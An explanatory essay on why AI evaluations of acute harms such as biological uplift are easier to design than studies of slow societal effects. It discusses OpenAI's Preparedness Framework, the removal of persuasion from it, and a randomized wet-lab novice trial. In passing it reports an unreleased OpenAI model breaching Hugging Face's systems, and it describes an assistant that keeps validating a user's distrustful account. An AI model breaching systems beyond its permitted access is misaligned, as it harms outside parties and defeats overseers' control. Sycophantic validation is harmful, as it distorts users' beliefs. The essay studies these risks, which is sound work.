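# Why acute-harm evaluations of AI are easier to design than evaluations of its long-run societal effects

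## What acute and slow harms are, and what an AI evaluation does

An AI evaluation is a planned procedure for producing evidence about an AI system or its effects to inform a decision, often whether to release a new model and with what safeguards. The system is usually a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers and government institutes now routinely test whether a model could help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack. They far less often test how years of AI use affect an economy, the way people form beliefs, or a democracy.

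Much of the reason is visible in two questions that a government might put to its advisers:

- Does this model help a novice complete dangerous laboratory work?
- Is AI weakening citizens' ability to hold governments to account?

The laboratory question has an actor (a novice), a task (the laboratory work) and an end point (the work succeeds or fails). The accountability question has none of these. "Citizens" are the people who would lose something, but the question doesn't specify who is using AI or for what. The worry could be about chatbots that answer voters' questions, software that a ministry uses to sort complaints, or newspapers that lose readers to AI summaries. There is also no act whose completion would settle the question.

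*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) proposes that any inquiry into an AI system should fit the form "measure the amount of a concept in instances from a population". The laboratory question fits this form easily, because it measures the share of successes in attempts at a procedure by novices who have the model. The accountability question is harder to fit, because somebody has to decide whether the instances are elections, court rulings or conversations with a chatbot, and reasonable people will disagree.

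### The working terms

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as any systematic assessment of a system's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts, before or after release. For example, a developer might put several hundred virology questions to an unreleased model and use the score to choose its safeguards. Inside companies, however, "evals" mostly means benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with no human participants, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). This narrower meaning excludes most methods that could bear on the accountability question.

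Tests for acute harm usually start from a threat model, which is a stated causal path from an actor and a capability to a specific harm. For example, a person with some undergraduate biology might use a model's advice to produce a known pathogen and then release it. From the threat model, a developer sets a capability threshold in advance, which is the level of model ability at which it says it will add safeguards. Developers publish these thresholds in their safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collects the wording. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry is the ability to give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021.

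OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches the "High" threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. The stricter "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reports preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. In a separate statement, OpenAI said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

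The "assistance" in OpenAI's biology threshold is known in the field as uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have. Suppose 10 of 100 novices finish a procedure with textbooks and a search engine, and 25 of 100 finish when they also have a chatbot. The uplift is 15 percentage points. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the AI system, here a 10 percent completion rate. As *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out, "uplift" implies improvement, though AI can also make no difference or make people perform worse, and OpenAI has used the word for gains from one model version to the next.

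Nobody can watch the same novice make a first attempt both with and without the chatbot, so researchers compare groups. In a randomized trial, they assign people to those groups at random. If a coin toss for each of 200 volunteers decides who may use the chatbot, the two groups should start out much alike, so a large gap in completion rates probably comes from the chatbot. Researchers have run a trial like this with novices in a working laboratory.

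The same guidelines propose a template that any well-scoped trial result should fit: in this population and task, assignment to AI access changed this human outcome by this much, compared with this counterfactual, over this period. Here is how well the two questions fit it.

| | Laboratory question | Accountability question |
|---|---|---|
| Population and task | Novices, one set procedure | Citizens of an unstated country, no task |
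| AI access | The model under test | "AI", in any form, whoever uses it |
| Outcome | Procedure completed or not | An ability, with no agreed measure |
| Counterfactual | Novices with ordinary tools | The same society without AI, which nobody can observe |
| Period | Days or weeks | Years, with no stated end |

An ability with no agreed measure is a construct, an abstract quality that researchers can assess only through indicators. A political scientist might assess democratic resilience, for example, through the independence of courts or the survival of opposition parties. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) argues that AI evaluation in general now deals with concepts like these, which are "abstract, often contested, and deeply intertwined with people and society". On that account, the laboratory question is an exception, because an observer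 can see whether the procedure worked.

A proxy is something measurable that stands in for the outcome of interest. Capability thresholds, for example, stand in for risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, describes them in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) as a compromise, because they are less direct than thresholds set on risk itself but easier to apply. The Forum concedes in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that capability thresholds alone may miss how people use a system after release, which can change its effect on society. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) calls capability a poor proxy for human impact, because models with comparable scores can behave differently enough to leave their users with different outcomes.

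The validity of a proxy measurement is the degree to which it supports the conclusion someone draws from it. A high score on multiple-choice virology questions is good evidence that a model knows virology, but much weaker evidence that a novice could use its advice in the lab. Even a flawless trial gives what *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls "a credible answer to the wrong question" if it measures the wrong outcome.

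### How a harm arrives

Acute harm is severe damage from an identifiable event, such as an attack, that people feel soon after it happens. A slow societal effect is a gradual change in a population or an institution caused by widespread use of AI. The distinction depends on how the harm happens, regardless of its severity.

Disaster agencies also distinguish sudden harms from slow ones. The *Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction*, the official glossary of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), defines a sudden-onset disaster as one triggered by a hazardous event that emerges quickly or unexpectedly, such as an earthquake or the failure of critical infrastructure. A slow-onset disaster emerges gradually, as drought and sea-level rise do, but can still be severe. Slow hazards often go unaddressed while their effects build up, sometimes irreversibly,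 according to UNDRR's *Overcoming barriers to proactive response in slow-onset disasters*.

The UNDRR glossary lists epidemic disease as slow-onset, whereas a deliberately caused epidemic is a standard example of acute AI harm. Any epidemic takes time to spread, but the AI case is acute because it starts with a release, an event that investigators can in principle trace and test designers can describe in a threat model. Some disaster researchers would drop the distinction between sudden and slow-onset disasters because, they argue, every disaster grows out of vulnerabilities that built up long before. Their argument also applies to AI, since a cyberattack on a hospital may succeed only because of years of neglected software updates. The distinction still matters to someone designing a test, because only the attack happens at an identifiable time.

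Even the most severe harms can develop slowly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts "decisive" risks, where one overwhelming event ends or cripples humanity, with "accumulative" ones, where smaller social harms build up until they pass a critical point. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, apply the idea to a single user. In their illustration, someone keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, so a reviewer who reads only one finds nothing to object to. But over many sessions the assistant keeps validating the same account, and other explanations become harder to consider. Li and colleagues do not claim that every system behaves this way. They add that the two kinds of harm can overlap, since a gradual process may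 include recognizable incidents and may contribute to a later catastrophe.

Many writers call slow societal effects "systemic risks". Bengio and colleagues use the phrase for risks that come from the way AI changes behavior, organizations and social structures, rather than directly from what a model can do. The European Union's AI Act, however, uses it for risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. That definition is wide enough to cover help with weapons, so a European document about systemic risk may be about acute harm.

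### Two cases on the border

Mental-health harm to individual users fits neither definition neatly. A reply that pushes a person in crisis toward self-harm is an identifiable event with prompt and severe results, so it counts as acute, and an evaluator can test for it by posing as such a user. Emotional dependence that grows over months is gradual, but it happens to one person rather than a population. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) treats harms from a single exchange, a longer conversation and prolonged use as different in kind, because the timescale determines what the harm consists of and whether the person can notice it. It cites a teenager's suicide, an identifiable event that followed cumulative exposure to more than 20,000 pieces of self-harm content shown by a recommendation system.

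Dependence or isolation becomes a slow societal effect only when it rises across many users, and by then its causes are hard to separate. Li and colleagues observe that when a person grows more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be causing the isolation, the person may have turned to it out of loneliness, or both. They also cite studies that found momentary drops in loneliness after people used AI companions, so a change in users is not necessarily a harm.

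A single influence operation before an election at first seems suited to laboratory testing, because it has an actor, a task (producing and spreading persuasive falsehoods) and a date on which voting ends. Bengio and colleagues accordingly classify influence and manipulation as malicious use, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. An evaluator can test in days whether a model helps a small team make convincing fake recordings faster than it could without the model.

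The damage is harder to classify, because it can be acute or slow. If one forged recording released two days before the vote changes the result, the harm is acute. If voters learn over several elections to distrust every recording, including genuine ones that show officials taking bribes, they lose some of their ability to hold governments to account. That loss is a slow harm that no single operation caused, even though each operation counts as an acute harm. A test of how much the model helps the operators covers only the operation.

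### How much work goes into slow effects

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including developers, government institutes and academics. It describes evaluations of model capabilities as "almost ubiquitous", though very uneven in rigor. It rates downstream impact assessment, the study of what AI does to people and institutions once it is in use, as the most direct way to study AI's effects, but "greatly under-emphasized" in current research. It also calls these effects "diffuse and systemic", which makes confident conclusions hard to reach. It cites an estimate that 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI. A test that recruits only users will miss effects on everyone else, who are also affected when a government escapes scrutiny.

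"Under-emphasized" is the contributors' judgment, and because they considered only technical research, they may undervalue work by economists and political scientists. Counts of published studies give mixed evidence. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), a review, found that only 11 percent of studies of AI's environmental impact dealt with systemic effects, while 58 percent dealt with the immediate effects of particular uses. In research on well-being, however, the most common topic has recently become social cohesion, which includes concentration of power, misinformation and the weakening of trust, so scholars are writing about matters close to the accountability question. Studies of how AI affects thinking remain rare.

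The shortage of data is more serious than the shortage of papers. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), which draws on audits in the Global South, complains that evaluators in richer countries spend most of their effort on models and that impact data "does not even exist". The second claim is overstated, since several AI companies now publish figures on how people use their products. But Bengio and colleagues, who record those releases, still find evidence particularly sparse on how AI interacts with social and institutional systems such as schools, hospitals and finance.

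Part of the explanation is mundane. An engineer can copy a dangerous answer, reproduce it and assign it to a team to fix, as Li and colleagues note, while a slow shift in someone's willingness to hear other views leaves no equally clear trace. They are right that this difficulty is no evidence that the harm is absent. It is no evidence that the harm exists, either, and finding out takes a design. Anyone who sets out to make one has five things to settle, in roughly this order:

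1. Choose the harm. A threat model does this for the laboratory question. For the accountability question somebody must first pick one route, out of many, from AI use to weaker scrutiny of governments.
2. Define what to measure. An observer can count completed procedures, but accountability needs indicators, and an argument that they stand for the right thing.
3. Find a comparison. Novices without the model are easy to recruit. Societies without AI are not.
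4. Wait long enough. A laboratory trial ends within weeks. Institutions change over years, and policymakers meanwhile face an "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and acting too late.
5. Decide what result calls for action. A developer can set a capability threshold before the test begins. For a decline in accountability, someone would have to say how large a fall is too large, and who should respond to it.

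## How harms get chosen for testing

The companies that build the most capable AI models usually choose which harms to test them for. OpenAI published its criteria in April 2025, in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. It makes a capability a "Tracked Category" only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI then tests for that capability before major releases and prepares safeguards in advance. The three areas that qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research.

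A company can't set a threshold for a risk it can't test for, so it seems reasonable to require that risks be measurable. But this requirement also excludes harms from testing because nobody has a test for them yet.

### Five criteria, applied to two harms

Two examples make the criteria easier to judge. The first is the attack already described, in which a novice makes and releases a known pathogen with a model's help. The second is a hypothetical, gradual decline in a country's public debate over ten years. People get their news from chatbots, local newspapers close, and voters in the same town no longer argue from the same facts.

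OpenAI counts a risk as plausible only if it can identify "a causal pathway for a severe harm" that frontier AI makes possible. The biological attack meets this criterion, and the decline of debate probably does too. But debate could decline through many pathways, including newspapers' lost income, changes in people's habits of checking what they read, and large volumes of cheaply produced text, and evidence about one is of little use in assessing the others.

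OpenAI calls a risk measurable only if it can test for capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". For biology, it tests whether a model can give useful information at five stages of an attack, from the first idea to the release. It is hard to name a capability that would track the decline of debate in the same way. Even persuasiveness, the most obvious candidate, would miss the example in which newspapers close because chatbots summarize their articles well enough, since a model can do that without persuading anyone. A mediocre model with a billion users might do more damage to debate than a far more capable one with a thousand. The criterion covers what a model can do, so it leaves out harms that depend mostly on how many people use the model.

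Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A deliberate epidemic could easily reach that level. Worse public debate might contribute to deaths only indirectly, for instance if a divided public ignores good advice during an epidemic, so the causal path is longer and less certain. A slow economic change could reach the dollar threshold more easily, if economists could agree on how much of the change to count as damage.

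A risk is net new if the tools available in 2021 could not have produced the same outcome at the same scale, at the same cost, or in the hands of the same kind of actor. In biology, OpenAI is concerned that a novice could now do what only better-trained people could do then. Public debate, however, already had many problems before 2021, which many people blame on partisan television and social media. AI may be speeding up the decline, but it would be very hard to identify which part could not have happened without it. A cheap propaganda campaign might qualify as net new because of its cost, but a general decline has no actor or budget to compare with 2021.

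The last criterion is that people feel the harm immediately, or that it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. An epidemic takes weeks to spread, but nobody can reverse the deaths. Slower harms can also meet the criterion if they have no feasible remedy. One could argue that a decline in public debate qualifies, because societies repair their institutions partly by arguing about them, so the decline would damage the means of repair. But this would be hard to prove in advance, because someone can always propose another remedy, such as better schools or subsidies for newspapers.

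A risk that fails these criteria can still get some attention. OpenAI lists "Research Categories" for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but aren't ready for tracking, and promises to work on threat models and measurements for them. One is help with nuclear and radiological weapons, even though OpenAI says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Self-improvement is a full Tracked Category, though OpenAI describes the acceleration it fears as "hard-to-track". A model reaches the "High" threshold in that category when its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Estimating such a diffuse effect on a whole organization takes a lot of judgment. So OpenAI has been willing to work on hard-to-measure risks when it was worried enough about them.

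### How persuasion left the list

OpenAI used to track persuasion. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework removed it from the Tracked Categories and didn't make it a Research Category either. OpenAI's reasons were that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level" and that persuasion risks do not meet the framework's definition of severe harm.

The argument about societal solutions is weaker than it looks, because it concerns who should respond to a risk, not whether to measure it. Cities measure air pollution even though no single factory can clean the air. OpenAI tracks biological risk even though that also needs societal solutions. Its plan for a model with "Critical" biological capability includes contributing to better public policy and pandemic preparedness. The severity argument is more consistent, because the framework sets a very high bar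 for severity.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what the company would use instead to handle persuasion: its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave; restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying; and investigations of misuse such as influence operations. OpenAI also said it would keep studying the persuasive and "relational" capabilities of its models, including their effects on emotional well-being. OpenAI can use the rules and investigations to catch a propagandist, but not to detect readers drifting from newspapers to chatbots, because nobody breaks a rule when that happens.

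Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions for Fortune in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, said OpenAI's decision "ignores context", since persuasion may be existentially dangerous to children, to people who know little about AI, or in authoritarian states. This is in effect an objection to the severity criterion, which counts victims and dollars without considering who the victims are. Oren Etzioni, whose organization TrueMedia offers tools against AI-manipulated content, thought the change was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. He also wondered whether OpenAI was simply seeking revenue, but offered no evidence about its motives.

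Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said more generally that it would be troubling if companies demoted risks just as their systems were "inching up" on them. Outsiders now have more difficulty seeing whether that is happening, because the same revision removed the "Low" and "Medium" grades. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the revision, defends the old grades as useful for thinking about how models differ.

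OpenAI also had defenders. Goldman and Kahn cite one, an unnamed AI safety researcher at another organization, who thought it reasonable to deal with persuasion through terms of service because it is difficult to evaluate before release and is a more amorphous and ambivalent risk than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. The difficulty of testing before release is the stronger reason, because help with biology is ambivalent too. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with chatbots got people to question conspiracy theories, so a persuasive model isn't necessarily harmful, but biological knowledge that helps an attacker can also help someone who is developing a vaccine.

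### What the current lists cover

OpenAI is revising the framework again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the rewrite on August 18, after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI said that day that the new version would combine its monitoring, alignment and security safeguards across training and deployment, but didn't mention persuasion.

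OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite by early December 2026. Its *Path to Astra*, from September 1, still applied the existing "Critical" threshold and linked to the 2025 framework. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, said OpenAI was working on a framework for documenting safety before large training runs, which may be the same project. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, is about containing models, testing their alignment and preventing misuse.

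Being on the list matters because it can change what a company does. After OpenAI determined on August 7 that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, it began to monitor all use of the model with tools. That finding and the Hugging Face breach also led it to pause one kind of training for two weeks and keep its largest planned run on hold. The framework sets no threshold for effects on public debate, so no finding about them could trigger similar measures under it.

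Regulation has meanwhile brought manipulation back. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, covers four risks: cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI sets out three capability tiers for each of the first three risks but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than evaluations before it. The newness of the subject can't fully explain the missing tiers, because OpenAI set out tiers for loss of control even though it calls most of them exploratory too.

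That document's definition of manipulation covers "strategic distortion of human behavior", with influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns as examples, all of which involve someone pursuing a goal. Its general definition of systemic risk includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage "arising from a single incident". This threshold is far lower than the Preparedness Framework's, but a slow effect doesn't meet it because it isn't a single incident. The definition doesn't strictly exclude gradual harms, though, because other severe harms can also count.

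The final version of the EU code, from July 2025, names the same four risks. Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament had complained about an earlier draft because it made testing for threats to democracy voluntary. The final text requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, which it describes as strategic distortion of behavior or beliefs that targets large populations or powerful decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to society as a whole. These could include a slow decline in public debate, but only if a company chooses to list it.

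Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI in September 2025, when it added a harmful-manipulation threshold to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations over the course of interactions, and severe harm would be likely to result. This allows for influence that builds up over many conversations. But the threshold requires both misuse and a high-stakes situation that Google has identified, so it doesn't cover the newspaper closures in the earlier example, which involve neither.

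### Two explanations of the gap

One explanation is that slow effects are harder to study. Testers can determine in a laboratory whether a model is able to find a software flaw, because the answer depends on the model and a few conditions they control. The same model's effect on public debate depends on a country's newspapers, schools and election rules, and on what companies build with the model, all of which keep changing. A chatbot that makes mistakes about politics may do little harm in a country with a trusted public broadcaster, but it could be the best source people have where the government controls the press. Testers cannot measure this difference by examining the model alone.

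A study of a slow effect also involves many more choices, such as whom to survey, which indicators to use and how many years to wait. Each choice lets the designers steer the study toward the answer they prefer, perhaps without noticing, and outsiders can't easily check whether they did. The result may be a guess that looks like a measurement. On this view, evaluators are right to run few such tests, because a bad one could reassure a government that ought to worry, or justify restrictions on something harmless.

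The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that previously worked on the harms of social media, wants many more tests but describes a similar difficulty. It points out that emotional dependency and the loss of critical thinking happen in people, so measuring them directly means following people over time, which is slow and expensive. Evaluators often score the model's behavior instead, such as how much it flatters users, which the Center compares to searching for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. But the link from flattery to harm is indirect and hard to prove.

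The other explanation is that the people who choose which harms to test respond to incentives. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that the press and social media reward evaluations that find something new and scary. Developers benefit as well, because a report that a model could help with cyberattacks also advertises its capabilities. A model that does something alarming 1 percent of the time attracts almost as much coverage as one that does it half the time, so careful measurement brings little extra attention.

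Leicht compares capability tests with tests of what models tend to do, but the argument extends easily to studies of society. A study finding that trust in courts had fallen by two points over six years, perhaps partly because of AI, would make a poor headline, and no developer would want it in a product announcement. Leicht also notes that many evaluation organizations depend on funders who care about AI safety. If those funders worry most about catastrophes, the organizations will mostly test for catastrophes.

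Lack of access to data is another obstacle. The Center for Humane Technology thinks AI companies are "almost certainly" tracking user welfare and worrying incidents internally, but without published data or detailed methods, nobody else can compare companies or repeat the work. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel et al., 2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 183 evaluations done after release. Developers' reporting on social impacts was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Academics and nonprofits covered bias and harmful content better, but they could not find out what only developers know, such as where training data came from. Developers said in interviews that such disclosures often got low priority unless they helped with sales or legal compliance. Most of these impacts are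 not slow societal effects in the sense used here, so the counts are better evidence of developers' incentives than of neglect of effects on democracy or public debate.

### What would separate them

Both explanations predict many tests for cyberattacks and few for effects on public debate. Their predictions differ for risks that are easy to measure but dull and for those that are hard to measure but frightening.

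| | Frightening | Dull |
|---|---|---|
| Easier to measure | Cyberattack skills: routine tests | Environmental impact, such as electricity use: developers' reporting has declined |
| Harder to measure | Help with nuclear weapons: OpenAI keeps it as a Research Category | Decline of public debate: few tests |

Developers tend to show more interest in nuclear risk than in reporting their electricity use, even though electricity use is easier to measure. This suggests that difficulty is not the main cause, and that incentives and priorities matter a good deal. But these are only two cases, and both have other explanations. Nuclear weapons are dangerous enough to justify research however hard it is, and companies may withhold electricity figures to hide the size of their training runs from competitors.

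A better test would remove the institutional obstacles. A government could pay several independent teams to study the same slow effect, give them all the same company data, and have them publish their methods before they start. If the teams reached similar answers, lack of money and access was probably the main problem. If they still disagreed because they had chosen different indicators or comparisons, the main problem would be the subject itself. Convincing but unpublished measurements in the companies' internal analyses would also support the institutional explanation, while many abandoned and inconclusive studies would suggest that the effect is hard to measure.

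## Building a test of acute uplift

A biological attack by a novice meets all five of OpenAI's criteria, and several teams have tried to measure how much AI would help with one. Most have asked volunteers to answer questions or write plans. In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site instead gave 153 novice volunteers 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks to complete a set of biology tasks. All had internet access, and half also had leading language models. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe it as the largest and longest trial of its kind.

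Designing such a trial takes seven steps, and each depends on some property of biological attacks that many other harms lack.

### From an attack to a set of tasks

The designers start by writing the threat model. Active Site wanted to know whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory work that they could not otherwise do, according to a researcher who helped run the trial (METR, 2026). Anthropic gives a fuller threat model in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety document it published with the model. Anthropic's concern is that a model could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain biological or chemical weapons and use them to catastrophic effect.

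Anthropic can be this specific because somebody has to decide to carry out an attack, and a test designer can describe that person's education, tools and aims. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) took this furthest in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons by Amazon and Nemesys Insights. They gave each participant a character to play, with a life history and a motive, and used only scenarios in which the attack was meant to cause at least 100 casualties.

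The next step is to divide the attack into bounded tasks. An attacker who fails at any necessary stage fails altogether, so a test can be informative even if it covers only part of the sequence. Active Site chose the part in which someone makes a virus from a known genetic sequence, and divided it into five tasks. Three formed the "core" sequence, one was a warm-up, and one tested a measurement skill used later. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so a novice who passed every task would still be some way from being able to carry out an attack. But if novices with AI can't complete the core tasks, they are unlikely to complete a longer sequence that includes them.

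Designers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they also need a harmless stand-in. They can find one because much of the skill is the same whether or not the material is dangerous. Active Site used a virus that causes no disease and cannot copy itself. The materials for the different tasks were also unrelated, so even a participant who finished every task would not have made anything dangerous. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that this virus is generally considered simpler to make than influenza, so failure in the trial is stronger evidence than success.

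Testing whether people can write a plan is easier than testing whether they can do the laboratory work. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The Institute listed no such trial at the six other developers it examined. Plans are quick to produce and easy to keep secret, but someone who can write a good plan may still lack the skill to carry it out in a laboratory.

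### People, access and grading

Active Site could recruit participants fairly easily because the feared actor is a novice, and novices are common. It advertised at universities around Boston, on social media and at community events. It accepted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and paid them by the hour with a bonus for finishing. About four in five participants were undergraduates. Gupta and colleagues set a minimum level of knowledge as well as a maximum. Their biology participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have completed a degree in the field.

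The match is still imperfect. A student who wants the bonus may give up sooner than someone who wants to kill people, but a more determined person might also do better without AI, so it is hard to say how this difference affects the measured uplift. Other threat models would be much harder to test. METR points out that testing whether AI helps a team of experts invent a new weapon would require recruiting expert teams and deciding what counts as success in research that nobody has done before.

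Active Site's trial was somewhat larger than the typical uplift study. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 uplift studies, which had a median of 110 participants.

The fifth step is to randomize access to the AI. Evaluators can do this when they can give it to one person and withhold it from another, and when one person's success doesn't change anyone else's chances. In Active Site's trial, everyone first took a four-hour course in using language models. An independent statistician then assigned 77 people to the group with models and 76 to the group with only the internet.

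To keep the groups apart, the researchers had them work in separate spaces on computers supplied by the study. The internet group's computers blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. Neither group could use email or messaging, and participants could read online forums but not post questions. Four people in the internet group later reported that they had occasionally used AI anyway, but Hong and colleagues found that excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

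The group with models could use any that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The trial therefore measured how much the models could help with those filters off. The group also got access to two models released during the eight weeks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version so that what is being tested doesn't change partway through. The change probably mattered little in a trial this short.

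The next step is blind grading, in which the graders don't know who had the AI. This is possible here because the work leaves a physical sample, which researchers can separate from the person who made it. Participants worked under pseudonyms such as "Wise Wolf" and labeled their samples with secret codes. Two couriers, who took no part in the grading, collected the samples and mixed the two groups' samples together. Staff then measured whether each sample met the criterion for its task. Participants knew whether they had a chatbot, and no design could hide that from them.

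Scoring written plans takes more judgment. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, experts who didn't know which group each plan came from scored each stage for accuracy and completeness, and estimated the chance that the plan would work. Two competent experts' estimates can differ in a way that readings from two laboratory instruments rarely do.

The last step is to compare the results with a criterion set in advance, so the designers must already know which outcome they fear. Active Site publicly registered its main outcome, completion of all three core tasks, before the participants began. The study had five tasks and many smaller stages, so a team that picked its main outcome afterward could probably find one to support whatever it already believed.

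Staff still made two small changes to the criteria after the study began. On the second day, they added an easier standard for the warm-up task so that more people could move on. After the sessions ended, they lowered the success threshold for one core task because participants hadn't received enough material to reach the original one. They made this change before they knew who was in which group, so they could not have used it to favor either.

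Active Site decided in advance what would count as a statistically significant difference, but it set no level of uplift at which a developer should act. Gupta and colleagues tied their study more closely to a decision. They defined "material" uplift beforehand as an improvement that was both statistically significant and large enough to matter. They confirmed it in only one of the four weapon domains, radiological, and the findings informed decisions about safeguards and release.

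### What the trial found

In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the internet group. The language-model group did slightly worse on the trial's main outcome, although two more completions would have put it ahead.

The P value for this comparison was 0.759, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable to them about 76 percent of the time. The trial therefore gives no evidence that AI helped people finish the sequence, but with only nine completions, the estimate is too imprecise to show that AI was useless. The data are compatible with a success rate in the AI group anywhere from a quarter of the internet group's rate to more than two and a half times that rate. The designers had planned for far higher completion rates, 18.8 percent with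 the internet and 40.4 percent with AI.

The clearest sign that AI helped came in the first core task, which involved keeping cells alive. In the group with models, 68.8 percent succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the internet group. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favor would appear about 6 percent of the time (P = 0.059), just above the 5 percent limit that Active Site had set. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider, 79.7 against 62.5 percent, and its P value was below the limit.

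This is suggestive, but there are reasons for caution. The trial tested several tasks separately without adjusting for the number of comparisons, which makes it more likely that at least one would show improvement by chance. It also used a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement and is easier to pass than a test for a difference in either direction.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and participant skill. They estimated that AI makes success about 1.4 times as likely on a "typical" task of this kind. Under the model's assumptions, there is a 95 percent probability that the ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62, and about an 86 percent probability that AI helps at least a little. If 20 of 100 novices would succeed at a task with the internet alone, the best estimate is that about 28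 would succeed with AI, but the true figure could plausibly be as low as 15 or as high as 52. For the core sequence itself, the estimated ratio was 1.32.

The pooled estimate deserves less weight than the registered outcome because the team chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Other versions of the model gave broadly similar results, however. People with AI also got further through the work, with higher completion than people without it at 21 of the 22 smaller stages the team tracked. These stages are not independent evidence, because anyone who gets ahead early in a task tends to be counted again at each later stage.

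The results suggest that AI in mid-2025 gave novices modest help and that a very large effect was unlikely. This surprised many experts. By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a roughly fourfold gain in accuracy when novices used AI on computer-based tasks.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) before the results came out. Their median forecast was that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the group with AI would finish. The virologists were furthest off, forecasting 30 and 40 percent.

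The survey also asked about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cost at least $1 trillion. After learning the results, the forecasters who answered again lowered their median estimate from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They said their estimate would be 0.7 percent if a later trial found success rates of 25 percent with AI and 5 percent without. These are guesses about a rare event, and the definition of an outbreak includes laboratory accidents. But the forecasters could say in advance how a given result would change their minds, because they had a fairly clear idea of how laboratory skill leads to an outbreak.

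### When a program can do the grading

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR argues that the money is a smaller obstacle than it looks, since some biology benchmarks have cost as much, and that skilled staff are harder to find. A developer typically has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, which is too short for a trial like this. METR therefore suggests running large trials about twice a year to check the faster tests that developers use in between.

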